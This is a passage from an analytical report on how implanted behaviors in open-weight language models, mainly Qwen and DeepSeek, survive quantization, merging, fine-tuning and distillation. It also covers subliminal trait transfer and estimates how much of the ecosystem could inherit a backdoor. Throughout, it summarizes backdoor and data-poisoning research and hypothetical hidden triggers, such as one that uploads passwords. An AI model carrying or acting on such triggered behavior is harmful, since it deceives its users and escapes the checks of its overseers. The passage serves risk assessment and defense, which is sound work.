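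*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that backdoor triggers kept working more than 90% of the time at every precision tested. Only one of five defenses detected the triggers at full precision, and it failed at 8 bits. The defenses come mostly from research on image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it suggests that compression can hide an implanted behavior from a scanner without removing it.

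Compressing a model can even activate a behavior. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes translation models that never confused friend and foe at full precision but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantization. Test results for the original Qwen therefore can't be assumed to hold for a volunteer's 4-bit copy.

### Merging

A simple merge keeps the common base at full strength and adds a scaled share of each parent's changes. If somebody added a behavior to only one parent, scaling that parent's changes by 0.5 halves the change that produces the behavior. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that merging at 0.5 dilutes such behaviors, and it treats merging as a defense.

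However, merging doesn't reliably dilute a parent model's behavior. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) shows that a merged language model can inherit a triggered behavior from one compromised parent. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which merging several seemingly harmless models produced a harmful one, though the attacker had to control all of the merged models.

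These studies put the behavior in one of the specialized models being merged. If the publisher had put it in the base, both models would probably carry it, leaving no clean one to dilute it. For example, TylorShine's merge of DeepSeek R1 and Rakuten's model subtracts DeepSeek-V3 from Rakuten's model, which would mostly cancel out a behavior in V3's original weights. But R1 descends from the same weights, so the merged model could still inherit the behavior from R1.

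### Continued pretraining

Some developers train a base model on far more text than ordinary fine-tuning uses, which gives each weight more chances to change. Cursor did this with code, and Humain did it with more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakens implanted behaviors. How quickly they weakened depended on how they had been implanted, even though all of them had worked almost perfectly at the start.

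The content of the text still matters. A trillion tokens of Arabic would probably do more to a behavior that affects Arabic answers than to one triggered by a comment in a computer program. Laboratory results don't show how much of a behavior would remain after a run of that length. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the entire pretraining used 100 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Humain added to MiniMax-M3.

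### Removing a known trait from DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 refused many questions about Chinese politics or answered them with official slogans. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to try to remove this behavior.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship, producing R1 1776. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts about them. It then prepared factual answers in R1's reasoning style and fine-tuned R1 on them. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% of sensitive questions and R1 1776 censored none.

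Perplexity ran that test itself, with human and AI judges, according to its Hugging Face page for the model, *R1 1776*. *R1dacted* (2025) independently found the same result using 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. R1 1776 censored none of them.

| Test | DeepSeek R1 | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Censored answers to Perplexity's 1,000 prompts | About 85% | 0% |
| Censored answers to the 10,030 prompts in *R1dacted* | 100%, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored | 0% |
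| Correct answers on the AIME 2024 math contest | 80.96% | 79.8% |

Microsoft did much the same with about 350,000 examples on topics where R1's answers were biased, plus 110,000 safety examples. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that, in a test, the model "blocked" 99.3% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. This is evidently an error for "unblocked", since the page describes the result as a success that matches R1 1776.

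Removing the refusals did not always produce good answers. *R1dacted* also got the original R1 to answer 97.86% of the censored prompts by making it start reasoning before it replied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared these answers with R1 1776's and judged the original model's more accurate 58% of the time. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges make mistakes, but the comparison shows that R1 already had much of the knowledge it needed. Perplexity mainly had to stop the model from withholding that knowledge, which is easier than teaching it new facts.

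*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) supports this reading. Training for honesty was among the best ways to get true answers from censored Chinese models, but so were several methods that changed only the prompt.

Perplexity reported almost no loss on its benchmarks for R1 1776, but Microsoft found that the model had become significantly worse at math problems in Chinese. A developer who tests mainly in English can easily miss this kind of damage.

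### Censorship that returned after compression

Perplexity also released a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, which descends from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched this smaller model for subjects it would not discuss. At full precision, it answered questions on all the politically sensitive topics they compared. The 8-bit version refused to discuss ten groups of topics, and when asked about Tiananmen Square, it skipped its reasoning and declined to answer.

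A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running a quantized version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. The clean result in *R1dacted* also came from Perplexity's service, so the test either ran after the fix or used a version without the fault.

The size of the weight changes is a plausible explanation. If fine-tuning moved each weight by 0.0002 and the 8-bit grid had steps of 0.0008, only about one weight in four would round to a different value than before. Those weights would change by a full step, and the rest would keep their old rounded values. The changes would be right on average but very noisy, and a small recent correction is easier to lose in such noise than a behavior that the original developer trained in firmly.

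Nobody has shown that this is what happened to R1 1776. But the case shows that a derivative can pass its developer's tests and then regain an ancestor model's trait after a routine technical step. The Hugging Face page for the full-size model lists 12 quantized versions, and each would need its own test.

### Why an unknown trait is harder to remove

Perplexity was able to remove R1's refusals because it could write examples that triggered them. These examples activated the units behind the refusals during training, so gradient updates could change those units. Perplexity could also measure the refusals before and after training, and continue training until they stopped.

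A developer who doesn't know the trigger can do neither. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, so a set of 40,000 prompts is very unlikely to include the right one. General safety training might include something close to the trigger by luck. It could also make the problem worse. In *Sleeper Agents*, training models on inputs meant to provoke the bad behavior may have taught them to recognize the real trigger more precisely.

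Searching for the trigger has produced partial results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one method on a Llama 2 model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt starts with a particular deployment marker. The method correctly pointed to phrases about deployment, but none of the prompts it found set off the behavior. The cluster of similar phrases would still be a useful clue for a developer.

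*Malice in Agentland* includes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal signals. It flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of the harmless ones in one setting and 100% in the other, so a developer would soon turn it off.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had better results with a method that doesn't require finding the trigger. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, they assumed that the model contained an unknown triggered behavior. They trained in a second behavior with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. The first step alone erased about 56% of the unknown behaviors. In other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new behavior instead. The second step removed nearly all of what remained. The unknown behavior fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one version of the method and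 in 14 of 18 with another.

This is the most encouraging result for derivative makers, because the researchers did not use the hidden trigger to remove the behavior. They did need the trigger to check the outcome, which a real developer could not do. When the model contained two to four behaviors at once, the method's first step erased a smaller share of them, about 36%. Huang and colleagues also tested only one small model, in which they had implanted the behaviors themselves by fine-tuning. A large publisher could train a behavior in over months or make it more durable, and nobody has shown that the method can remove a behavior implanted that way.

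The cause of a behavior may remain in a model after the behavior disappears. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's middle layers after the harmful action had stopped. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result for models of up to 14 billion weights, which researchers had edited to change the models' behavior. Later fine-tuning sometimes restored the old behavior, but the edit remained.

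## How traits pass through model-generated training data

A model can pick up another model's traits by training on text the other model wrote, even without receiving any of its weights. If the text displays the trait, as a refusal or a slanted answer does, a model of any design can learn it. Researchers have also seen traits pass through text with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers, but this works much better when the two models start from the same base. Developers trained several Western open-weight models from scratch partly on text generated by Qwen and DeepSeek.

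### Distillation step by step

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each position in an answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. For a prompt *x* and an answer with *N* tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

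*L* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ log *p*ₛ(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *p*ₛ is the student's probability. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities, *p*ₜ, can train on those instead of on the finished text:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log(*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*))

Here *v* runs through the whole vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens so far.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. If the teacher writes "so", the student's loss on that word is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Training on the word raises the student's probability for "so" but provides no information about the teacher's probabilities for the other two words. The loss on the full probabilities is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.09, and reducing it moves all three of the student's probabilities toward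 the teacher's.

On-policy distillation is a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a preference passed to the student in fewer training steps with this method than with training on text sampled from the teacher.

Training on a model's full probabilities requires access to them and works best if both models divide text into the same tokens. Training on sampled text has neither restriction, so anyone can save Qwen's answers, post them as a dataset and use them to train a model of a different design.

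### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek trained the small models it released with R1 on sampled text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek trained each small model on the whole set two or three times, without reinforcement learning.

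An intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to train both the final R1 and the six small distilled models. If DeepSeek had later added a trait in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, the distilled models would not have it.

| Distilled model | Source of the weights | Original license | Score on the AIME 2024 math contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Apache 2.0 | 28.9% |
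| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Apache 2.0 | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Apache 2.0 | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Apache 2.0 | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% |

The examples made a large difference. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on the same contest, while the distilled version scored 72.6%.

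On the model page for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek names both the base model (Meta's Llama) and the teacher (DeepSeek-R1), but a family tree built from base_model tags would show the model as purely American.

### Traits that show in the text

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's examples probably inherited refusals on Chinese politics as well as reasoning. Perplexity's smaller R1 1776 is derived from that model, and its refusals returned after it was compressed. Meta had no apparent reason to train Llama to refuse such questions, so the refusals most likely came from DeepSeek's examples.

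A student model trained on thousands of evasive answers learns to evade, just as it would learn to write in short paragraphs if the teacher did. It learns to write careless code or prefer certain products the same way. This is ordinary imitation, and it doesn't depend on the student's base model. A developer who suspects such a trait can search the data for it and delete the examples.

Behavior tied to a secret trigger is much less likely to pass to a student through visible text, because the student's developer chooses the prompts. If none of 800,000 prompts contains the trigger, the data has no example of the behavior to imitate. Agents are a partial exception because they read files and web pages while they work, and a publisher could place the trigger in them.

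However, deleting every explicit mention of a trait doesn't always stop it from passing to another model. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose. Ordinary prose can hint at a trait through tone, word choice and subject matter, and a filter that looks for particular words can miss these hints.

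### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Their best-known experiment removes nearly all meaning from the data by using only numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

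1. They gave the teacher a standing instruction that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. They discarded every reply that was badly formatted or contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
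4. They put 50 questions to this student, 100 times each, including "What is your favorite animal?"

The student named cats more often after training only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they had found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues extended the effect to more animals by using larger adapters. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

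The filter cannot remove the signal because no single number means "cat". The instruction slightly changes the probabilities of many numbers, and the student learns those changes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes research that traced most of the effect to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the training removed most of the transfer.

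Favorite animals are harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites work in which backdoors transferred. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits have also passed through data more like what developers use, including computer code and written-out reasoning, which make up most of the R1 training set.

### Why a common base matters

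Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem about a single training step that helps explain why. As Tang and colleagues summarize it, a student that imitates the teacher's outputs moves, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher's change, provided that both started from the same weights.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a number question is *a* + *b*, and its score for cats is *b*. The teacher and student both start with these weights at zero. Training the teacher to like cats raises its *b* to 0.1, which also changes its number answer to 0.1. The student then trains only on that number answer. This raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05, so its number answer matches the teacher's. Its cat score is now also 0.05, half of the teacher's,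 although it never trained on questions about cats. If the student had a different base, its number answer might depend on *a* and a third weight, *c*. Learning the number would then leave its cat score at zero.

The general argument works the same way. Let Δₜ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about *J*Δₜ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate *η*, its weights change by

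Δₛ = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* Δₜ

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δₛ · Δₜ = *η* ‖*J*Δₜ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the developer picks. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, the student's step strengthens the same trait or leaves it unchanged. If the teacher and student have different base models, their *J* matrices differ, so the formula no longer contains a square and the overlap can be positive or negative.

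The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also allows an overlap of zero, so it does not guarantee a noticeable change in behavior. Only experiments can show how much of a trait passes in practice.

### What later experiments found

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal signals. They measured the average shift in the teacher's signals when it was told to love an animal. When they removed that shift while the teacher wrote numbers, the students no longer picked up the preference. For four of the 16 animals, the vector did not change Qwen's stated preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to the students. Models represent concepts differently, which would explain why the effect depends on the base model. A vector from the American model OLMo made OLMo worse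 at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

Tang and colleagues found more transfer between base models than Cloud and colleagues did. Most of their tests used 160-million-weight versions of Pythia, a family of small research models. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group trained on neutral numbers.

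| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common base is not necessary for transfer, but most students that didn't share one with their teacher gained little or nothing. Some gained much more, including one Pythia student that gained 61.1 points from a teacher with different starting weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so a developer would probably have rejected those students.

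On-policy distillation passed traits between different base models more easily. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. But this method gives the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a simplified version of the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-weight Pythia to a 410-million-weight one, though some still passed when teacher and student were the same model. Most of the transfer between different models in that test was therefore closer to ordinary imitation.

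The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues found that the effect vanished when they updated all of Qwen's weights instead of using an adapter, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, likewise report that the effect is usually absent under full fine-tuning. It returned when they used adapters or added penalties that limit how far the weights can move, and more training data made it stronger. Full fine-tuning lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that it doesn't require adapters.

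The effect also depends on context. The wolf preference appeared in 50.4% of answers when Nief and colleagues kept Qwen's default opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", but in only 12.9% when they left it out. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish carried a preference better than medical text did, which is mildly reassuring because few companies fine-tune on that kind of data.

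Other results suggest that someone deliberately passing on traits could do so more effectively than these experiments did with simple instructions. *Subliminal Steering* added a vector directly to the teacher and passed on whole phrases, which simple instructions had not done. Transferring one trait may also transfer related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that a teacher's preference for one color also increased the student's preference for similar colors.

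### Teachers and students with a common Qwen base

For subliminal learning, a common base means the same checkpoint, or at least the same starting weights, and belonging to the same model family isn't enough. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B, for example, have different numbers of weights, so they can't have started from the same ones. The usual practice of distilling a very large Qwen model into a small one therefore doesn't meet the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest.

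Developers who exchange data generated by small derivatives are more exposed to this transfer. One developer might fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a sales assistant and publish 10,000 of its conversations. Another could then use those conversations to train an adapter for a fresh copy of the same model, leaving the default instruction in place. This setup combines the same checkpoint, an adapter and a matching context, the conditions that produced strong transfer in the laboratory. The second model could pick up a bias from the first that neither developer knows about.

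Such matches become more common as developers build on fewer checkpoints. If Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives were split evenly among ten checkpoints, two derivatives picked at random would come from the same Qwen checkpoint about 5% of the time (10 × 0.069²). With only two checkpoints, the figure would be 24% (2 × 0.345²). These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because developers don't pair teachers and students at random.

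If Alibaba had implanted a behavior in a checkpoint, subliminal learning would often add little, because a student built on that checkpoint would already have the behavior. It would matter more if the student's developer had removed the behavior and then trained the student on text from a derivative that still had it, because the shared starting weights could help bring it back. None of these experiments tested that case.

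It is also unclear how well a triggered behavior would transfer this way. Blank and colleagues' explanation suggests that a constant preference, such as a liking for cats, transfers more easily than a rule like "upload the passwords when this comment appears". They found that instructions poorly approximated by a steering vector did not transfer. But backdoor research cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* shows that at least some triggered behaviors can transfer.

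### Qwen and DeepSeek text in Western models

American and European developers who train their own weights often use Chinese models to write part of the training data. Because the teacher and student models have different bases, traits are more likely to pass through the visible content of the data than through hidden patterns in it. The amount of such data varies widely, and developers often report it only in part.

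*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained its Olmo 3 model on a further 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. Reasoning text generated by QwQ, an Alibaba model, made up 1.87 billion of these tokens. Two other collections of reasoning text, OpenThoughts2 and Llama Nemotron, made up 1.25 billion each. Their names don't identify the models that generated them, so the share from Chinese models is at least 1.87% and may be higher.

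The chip company Nvidia uses Chinese teacher models more extensively. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, science and code and from Qwen3-235B for conversation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports using text generated by Chinese models in both pretraining and fine-tuning. For pretraining, Qwen3 models summarized 5.4 million court decisions, wrote factual questions and reasoned through moral dilemmas. The moral reasoning seems more likely than the court summaries to carry the values of the model's publisher.

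Nvidia's fine-tuning data included about 370,000 conversations that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated while using a computer's command line. Qwen3-Coder and models from two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, generated more examples of agents performing tasks. Nvidia had a practical reason to use such data, since adding its legal collection, much of which Qwen3 had written or cleaned, raised a smaller Nemotron model's average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7.

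Nvidia filtered the software-repair examples mainly for quality. It rejected those in which the agent kept alternating between edits and tests without progress, or used certain commands that move code between machines. This filter could miss an unusual upload or a subtle security flaw. A teacher that misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000 would do so in about four of 370,000, probably too few to teach the student much, but a coding flaw in 5% of the conversations would appear in 18,500 of them.

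Chinese models can also influence training by scoring another model's answers, without writing any of the training text. During reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia scored Nemotron's answers with a reward model built on Qwen3. If the reward model gave higher scores to evasive answers on some topic, training would make Nemotron more likely to give such answers.

Other developers then train their models on this text when they use Nvidia's datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an Italian "sovereign" model, says the model's developers used Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, which Nvidia generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset takes on terms from the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses.

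*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same dataset. The model's developers took about 337 billion tokens from it and repeated them three to six times, for a total of about 1.57 trillion tokens, or 6.7% of the whole training mix. These token counts assume that the report's figures are in billions.

| Model | Stage | Source of the text or scores | Quantity |
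|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Midtraining | QwQ | 1.87 billion tokens, 1.87% of that stage |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* | Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B | Part of about 80 billion tokens |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Pretraining | Qwen3 | 5.4 million legal summaries, plus several question sets |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 370,000 conversations |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Fine-tuning | Qwen3-Coder | No separate figure |
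| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reinforcement learning | Reward model built on Qwen3 | Scores only |
| *EngGPT2* | Instruction data | Qwen3 and DeepSeek, through Nvidia's dataset | No separate figure |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | Pretraining | Qwen3 and DeepSeek, through Nvidia's dataset | About 1.57 trillion tokens with repeats, 6.7% of the mix |

These shares measure exposure but are a poor guide to influence. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens greatly changed how Llama-3.1-8B solves problems because they came at the end of training and focused on one skill. A much larger set of court summaries written by Qwen might barely change a model's behavior outside law.

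Nvidia's final training stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra could pass on some of what its own models had learned from text generated by Chinese models. The company trained more than ten specialist teacher models and combined their skills in a single student model through on-policy distillation. The teachers probably started from the same Nemotron base as the student. If so, a trait that one of them had picked up from DeepSeek's or Qwen's examples would be more likely to pass to the finished model.

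US agencies say Chinese companies also distill American models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

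## How much of the ecosystem would inherit an implanted behavior

If Alibaba had implanted a behavior in one of its most popular checkpoints, the behavior would probably be present in about 5% of open-model use. If it had done so in every Qwen release since April 2025, the share would be about 21%. These rough estimates combine download counts with assumptions about how people use the models. The share of use in which the behavior would ever switch on is much less certain because it depends mainly on the trigger.

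### The formula

A checkpoint's behavior can reach users by several routes. People can run the checkpoint unchanged, run a compressed copy, or run a fine-tuned or merged derivative. They can also run a different model that learned from its text. Each route *r* has three values:

- *u*ᵣ is the share of all open-model use that goes through the route.
- *s*ᵣ is the survival probability, the chance that the behavior is still there at the end of the route.
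- *t*ᵣ is the share of that surviving use in deployments that ever meet the trigger. A deployment is one model that somebody has put to work.

Adding up the routes gives the exposed share *E*, the inherited share *I* and the active share *A*:

*E* = Σᵣ *u*ᵣ

*I* = Σᵣ *u*ᵣ *s*ᵣ

*A* = Σᵣ *u*ᵣ *s*ᵣ *t*ᵣ

Each deployment should count toward only one route. If a model went through two steps, multiply the behavior's probabilities of surviving each one. For example, if the behavior has a 40% chance of surviving fine-tuning and a 90% chance of surviving compression, it has a 36% chance of surviving in a compressed copy of a fine-tuned model.

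The values for *s*, the share of fine-tuned models that keep the behavior, come from experiments that measured how often a single fine-tuned model obeys the trigger (in 20% of tests, for example). Nobody has fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a compromised model in different ways to measure that share, so this section uses the single-model rate instead.

The value of *t* depends on how busy a deployment is. If each request has a probability *q* of containing the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* requests is

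*t* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance that it appears on the first day is 55% for a customer-service assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day and 0.1% for a hobbyist who sends 100 requests a day.

### One popular checkpoint

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 133.8 million downloads as of May 23, 2026, according to the checkpoint lists in Lambert and Brand's appendix. Their regional totals stop in March, so dividing the checkpoint's downloads by a regional total would overstate its share. The mismatch is large, since the 27 Qwen checkpoints in the appendix add up to 1.32 billion downloads, while the whole family had 942 million in March.

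The appendix provides a better denominator. It lists the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes, and together these 70 models had 2.35 billion downloads on the same day. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accounts for 5.7% of those downloads. Its true share is somewhat lower because the lists leave out less popular models.

The table divides the checkpoint's use among three routes, with half assumed to involve the unchanged model. The survival values for the other two routes are also assumptions, but they fall within the range found in the experiments on compression and fine-tuning.

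| Route | Share of the checkpoint's use (assumed) | Survival (assumed) | Contribution to the inherited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Compressed | 25% | 90% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned, adapted or merged | 25% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.7% |

If 1% of these deployments ever met the trigger, the active share would be 0.05%.

The split between routes is the weakest part of this calculation. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report, says 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so most published derivatives get little use. But companies such as Airbnb keep their customized models private, and a few of those could handle more requests than thousands of public ones.

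Compressed copies are also hard to count. Of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, Qwen published 54. Downloads of the rest are recorded on other publishers' pages and aren't included in the 133.8 million. The 5.7% is therefore a fair measure of exposure only if derivatives of this model are used about as much, relative to their parent, as derivatives of other popular models.

### Every release of one family from a given date

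Suppose instead that Alibaba had implanted the behavior in every model it released, starting with Qwen3 in April 2025. Fourteen checkpoints in the appendix are from Qwen3 or later, and together they have 594 million downloads, 25% of the total for the 70 models. With the same assumptions about routes and survival, the inherited share is 21%. If 1% of deployments met the trigger, the active share would be 0.2%.

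Qwen checkpoints together account for 56% of the downloads in the appendix, and the family accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. A single compromised release would reach a much smaller share, because the family has more than 460 models, according to Fortune. The most downloaded, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, accounts for 8.8% of the downloads in the appendix.

Derivative counts show the same difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,027 declared fine-tunes, according to the Hugging Face page for one derivative, Zwwwwwq's *PERM-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*. That is 2% of the 151,448 derivatives of all Qwen models. The real proportion is higher, since the 3,027 doesn't include adapters, merges, compressed copies or fine-tunes of fine-tunes.

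Models of different sizes have separate weights, so a behavior in the 7-billion-weight model doesn't spread to the 0.6-billion one by itself. To reach the whole family, Alibaba would have to implant the behavior again in each model or put it in training data that they all use. A behavior can spread more easily between models of the same size. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, so a behavior implanted in Qwen2.5-7B could reach users of both.

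### A trait carried only by generated data

The third case assumes that DeepSeek's R1 had an unwanted trait and that other models could get it only by training on text R1 generated. The models most likely to inherit it are the six smaller ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Two of them are in the appendix, with 29.3 million downloads, or 1.2% of the total. Each of the other four must have had fewer downloads than the tenth model in its size class, which limits the six together to about 145 million, or 6%. A reasonable middle value is 3%.

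No published study gives a transfer rate for this situation, so the survival rates here are guesses. For a trait visible in the text, such as evasive answers on a political topic, a survival rate of 50% seems plausible and gives an inherited share of 1.5%. For a behavior tied to a secret trigger, a survival rate of 1% would give an inherited share of 0.03%.

The second value assumes that the trigger was almost never in the prompts. But DeepSeek chose the prompts for these six models, and a dishonest publisher could deliberately include the trigger to pass the behavior on.

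Models trained partly on text generated by Chinese models would add some exposure. Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, about 1.5% of Lambert and Brand's March total. Even if all of them were trained on some R1 output, R1 was one source among many, so the survival value for these models should be much lower than for the distilled models.

| Case | Exposed share | Inherited share | Active share if 1% of deployments meet the trigger |
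|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone | 5.7% | 4.7% | 0.05% |
| Every Qwen release from April 2025 | 25% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Visible trait in R1's text | 3% | 1.5% | 0.015% |

### Existing and future copies

All three cases assume that the behavior was there from the start. A publisher could not add one later to copies that people had already downloaded, because those copies are files on other people's computers and can run without any contact with the publisher. For the same reason, a publisher that found a flaw in an old release could not repair the copies in use.

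But a publisher can change the files that future users download. The file history for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows 13 sets of changes in about its first six months, including updates to the settings file and the description. These changes were routine maintenance, but the publisher could replace the weights the same way. Software that checks for a newer version at startup would then download the replacement, even for a user who already had the original.

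Developers can prevent this by specifying an exact version or comparing the file's hash with a known value. Few seem to take such precautions. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined the code of 817 software projects that use models flagged by a security scanner. None of the recurring patterns it found included a check of the model's origin.

A behavior introduced only in new releases would also take time to spread, because developers keep using old models. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2026 was released that year, and 13 were from 2022. That list includes search tools and other models that don't generate text, but language models show a similar delay. The four Qwen3.5 models that Lambert and Brand followed had 26.4 million downloads after 60 days, about 1% of the 2.35 billion downloads in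 the appendix. Qwen3 and its successors took 13 months to reach 25%.

Old checkpoints also keep gaining derivatives. The page for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* has an apparently earlier copy of the list of fine-tunes, which shows 2,625 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 400 fewer than the later count. An implant that Alibaba added to its models in 2026 would not affect derivatives of the original 2024 weights.

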